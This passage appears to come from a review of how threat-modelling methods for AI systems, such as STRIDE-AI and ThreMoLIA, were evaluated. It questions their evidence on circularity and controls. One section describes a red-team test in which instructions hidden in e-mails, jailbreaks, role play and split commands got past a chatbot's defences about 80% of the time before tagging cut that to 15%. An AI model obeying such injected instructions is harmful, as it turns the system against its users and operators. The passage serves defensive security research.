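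ThreatFinderAI's evaluation has some of this problem. The catalogue it tests contains 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts found. Von der Assen and colleagues present this as a favourable comparison, but the experts had compiled their threats from industry reports and academic literature, the same kind of material that went into the catalogue. A threat missing from that material could easily be missing from both.

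ASTRIDE's before-and-after examples are more clearly circular. Bandara and colleagues trained the models on diagrams labelled with threats such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and the trained models then reported more of these threats. This shows that the models learned to give the kind of answer they were trained on, but not that the answers match a real agent's weaknesses.

The mail-system study is less circular because the OWASP Top 10 wasn't the direct source of all three methods, though ThreatFinderAI uses another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange. The clearest difference between the methods in the study still comes from their contents, because ADMIn's list of attacks includes prompt injection and the AIaaS framework's doesn't. Someone could have found this difference by reading the two lists, without studying a company or using a data flow diagram.

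Matching PHANTOM-B's letters to the OWASP list doesn't show which threats a team would think of in an hour. The matching would make PHANTOM-B look good too, because its H corresponds to misinformation and its O to much of excessive agency, two categories that all three methods missed.

Scandariato and colleagues also graded STRIDE against its own threat trees, so the students may have missed an even larger share of the real threats. The result is informative anyway, because the students had those trees and still missed most of the threats in them. People given a list that contains an attack may still miss it because they run out of time or fail to see how it applies, and comparing lists can't measure how often this happens.

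### Attack success falls from 80% to 15%

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their 2026 version of STRIDE-AI on a chatbot that answers questions about a fictional company's products. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, and added customers' e-mails to its context. STRIDE-AI redefines elevation of privilege as getting past a model's safety training, and the researchers identified instructions hidden in e-mails as a likely threat of this kind.

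They then tried 50 hostile prompts, three times each. The prompts were of five types, including direct jailbreaks, role play, and commands split into harmless-looking pieces. Two reviewers judged the responses and counted about 80% as successes for the attacker.

Next, they removed markup from retrieved documents and placed each e-mail between tags that marked where the outside text began and ended. When they repeated the test, about 15% of attacks succeeded.

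The two changes are the obvious explanation for the fall, since a threat model can't stop an attack until somebody acts on it. STRIDE-AI contributed to the fall only if the team would have chosen worse defences without it, which seems unlikely here. Prompt injection was already first on OWASP's list, and marking outside text as data is a common response to it, so a developer who had read that one entry might have made the same changes.

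Control groups would help show whether STRIDE-AI itself improves a chatbot's defences. One team could analyse the chatbot with STRIDE-AI, another with ordinary STRIDE, and a third with only the OWASP list. Each team would choose its own defences, and the researchers would attack all three versions. If the STRIDE-AI version resisted more attacks, and repeating the experiment with new teams gave the same result, the improvement would be partly due to the method.

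The success rate of direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, even though these attacks usually arrive in the user's own message and both changes concern retrieved text. The team may have made other changes to the prompt that the paper doesn't describe. The figures must also be approximate, because each type of attack had 30 trials and the reported 85% for role play would mean 25.5 successes.

The lower rate may not last if attackers adapt their prompts to the tags, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz assess the remaining risk as medium.

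### STRIDE and an adapted method side by side

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It avoids much of the circularity by using applications that other people built with deliberate flaws, so the results can be checked against a list of known weaknesses. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application, has 63, including ten in its AI customer support.

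They compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, the STRIDE program that Rehberger used for Husky AI, with their own method, ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to analyse the diagrams with several catalogues, including STRIDE, ATLAS, OWASP's AI lists and lists of conventional attacks. Neither program received the list of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then decided whether any proposed threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

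| Known flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA's best result |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat (7) | 4 | 7 |
| VulnBank, AI customer support (10) | 0 | 10 |
| VulnBank, all others (53) | 35 | 48 |

The middle row is the best evidence that adaptation helps. A STRIDE tool without AI knowledge found none of the AI flaws, although it did well on conventional ones such as weaknesses in the bank's session management.

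The other two rows suggest that much of ThreMoLIA's advantage is unrelated to AI threats. It found 23 more flaws than Microsoft's tool in VulnBank, and 13 of these were outside the AI customer support. It also did better on AzureGoat, where none of the seven flaws involves AI. This advantage could come from GPT-5's general knowledge, the conventional catalogues, or both.

ThreMoLIA also received more information on VulnBank. Its best result there combines two configurations that used project documents in addition to the diagram. With only the diagram, it found 46 flaws, still more than the 35 that Microsoft's tool found. Adamov and colleagues ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and combined the results, but they ran Microsoft's tool only once.

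The score didn't penalise false alarms, so a program that proposes more threats has more chances to match a flaw. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid. That is true, but a team still has to read every threat. The comparison could also be biased, because the researchers were testing their own method and an expert had to judge what counted as a match. GPT-5 may have seen the two public applications during training. The researchers renamed both to make them harder to identify, but the model might still have recognised their designs.

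The comparison lacks a test of GPT-5 on the same diagrams with STRIDE alone. If GPT-5 still found eight of the ten AI flaws, the AI catalogues would account for only two. GPT-5 was probably trained on a lot of text about prompt injection, so it might find such flaws under the ordinary STRIDE headings, as a human specialist could. Testing human analysts with STRIDE would be just as useful, because Microsoft's tool can only suggest threats its developers put into it.

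A better comparison would also consider how much each threat matters. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies of conventional systems. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with both methods, but those who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. With an AI catalogue, a team might instead report many more threats without finding any more that it needs to fix.
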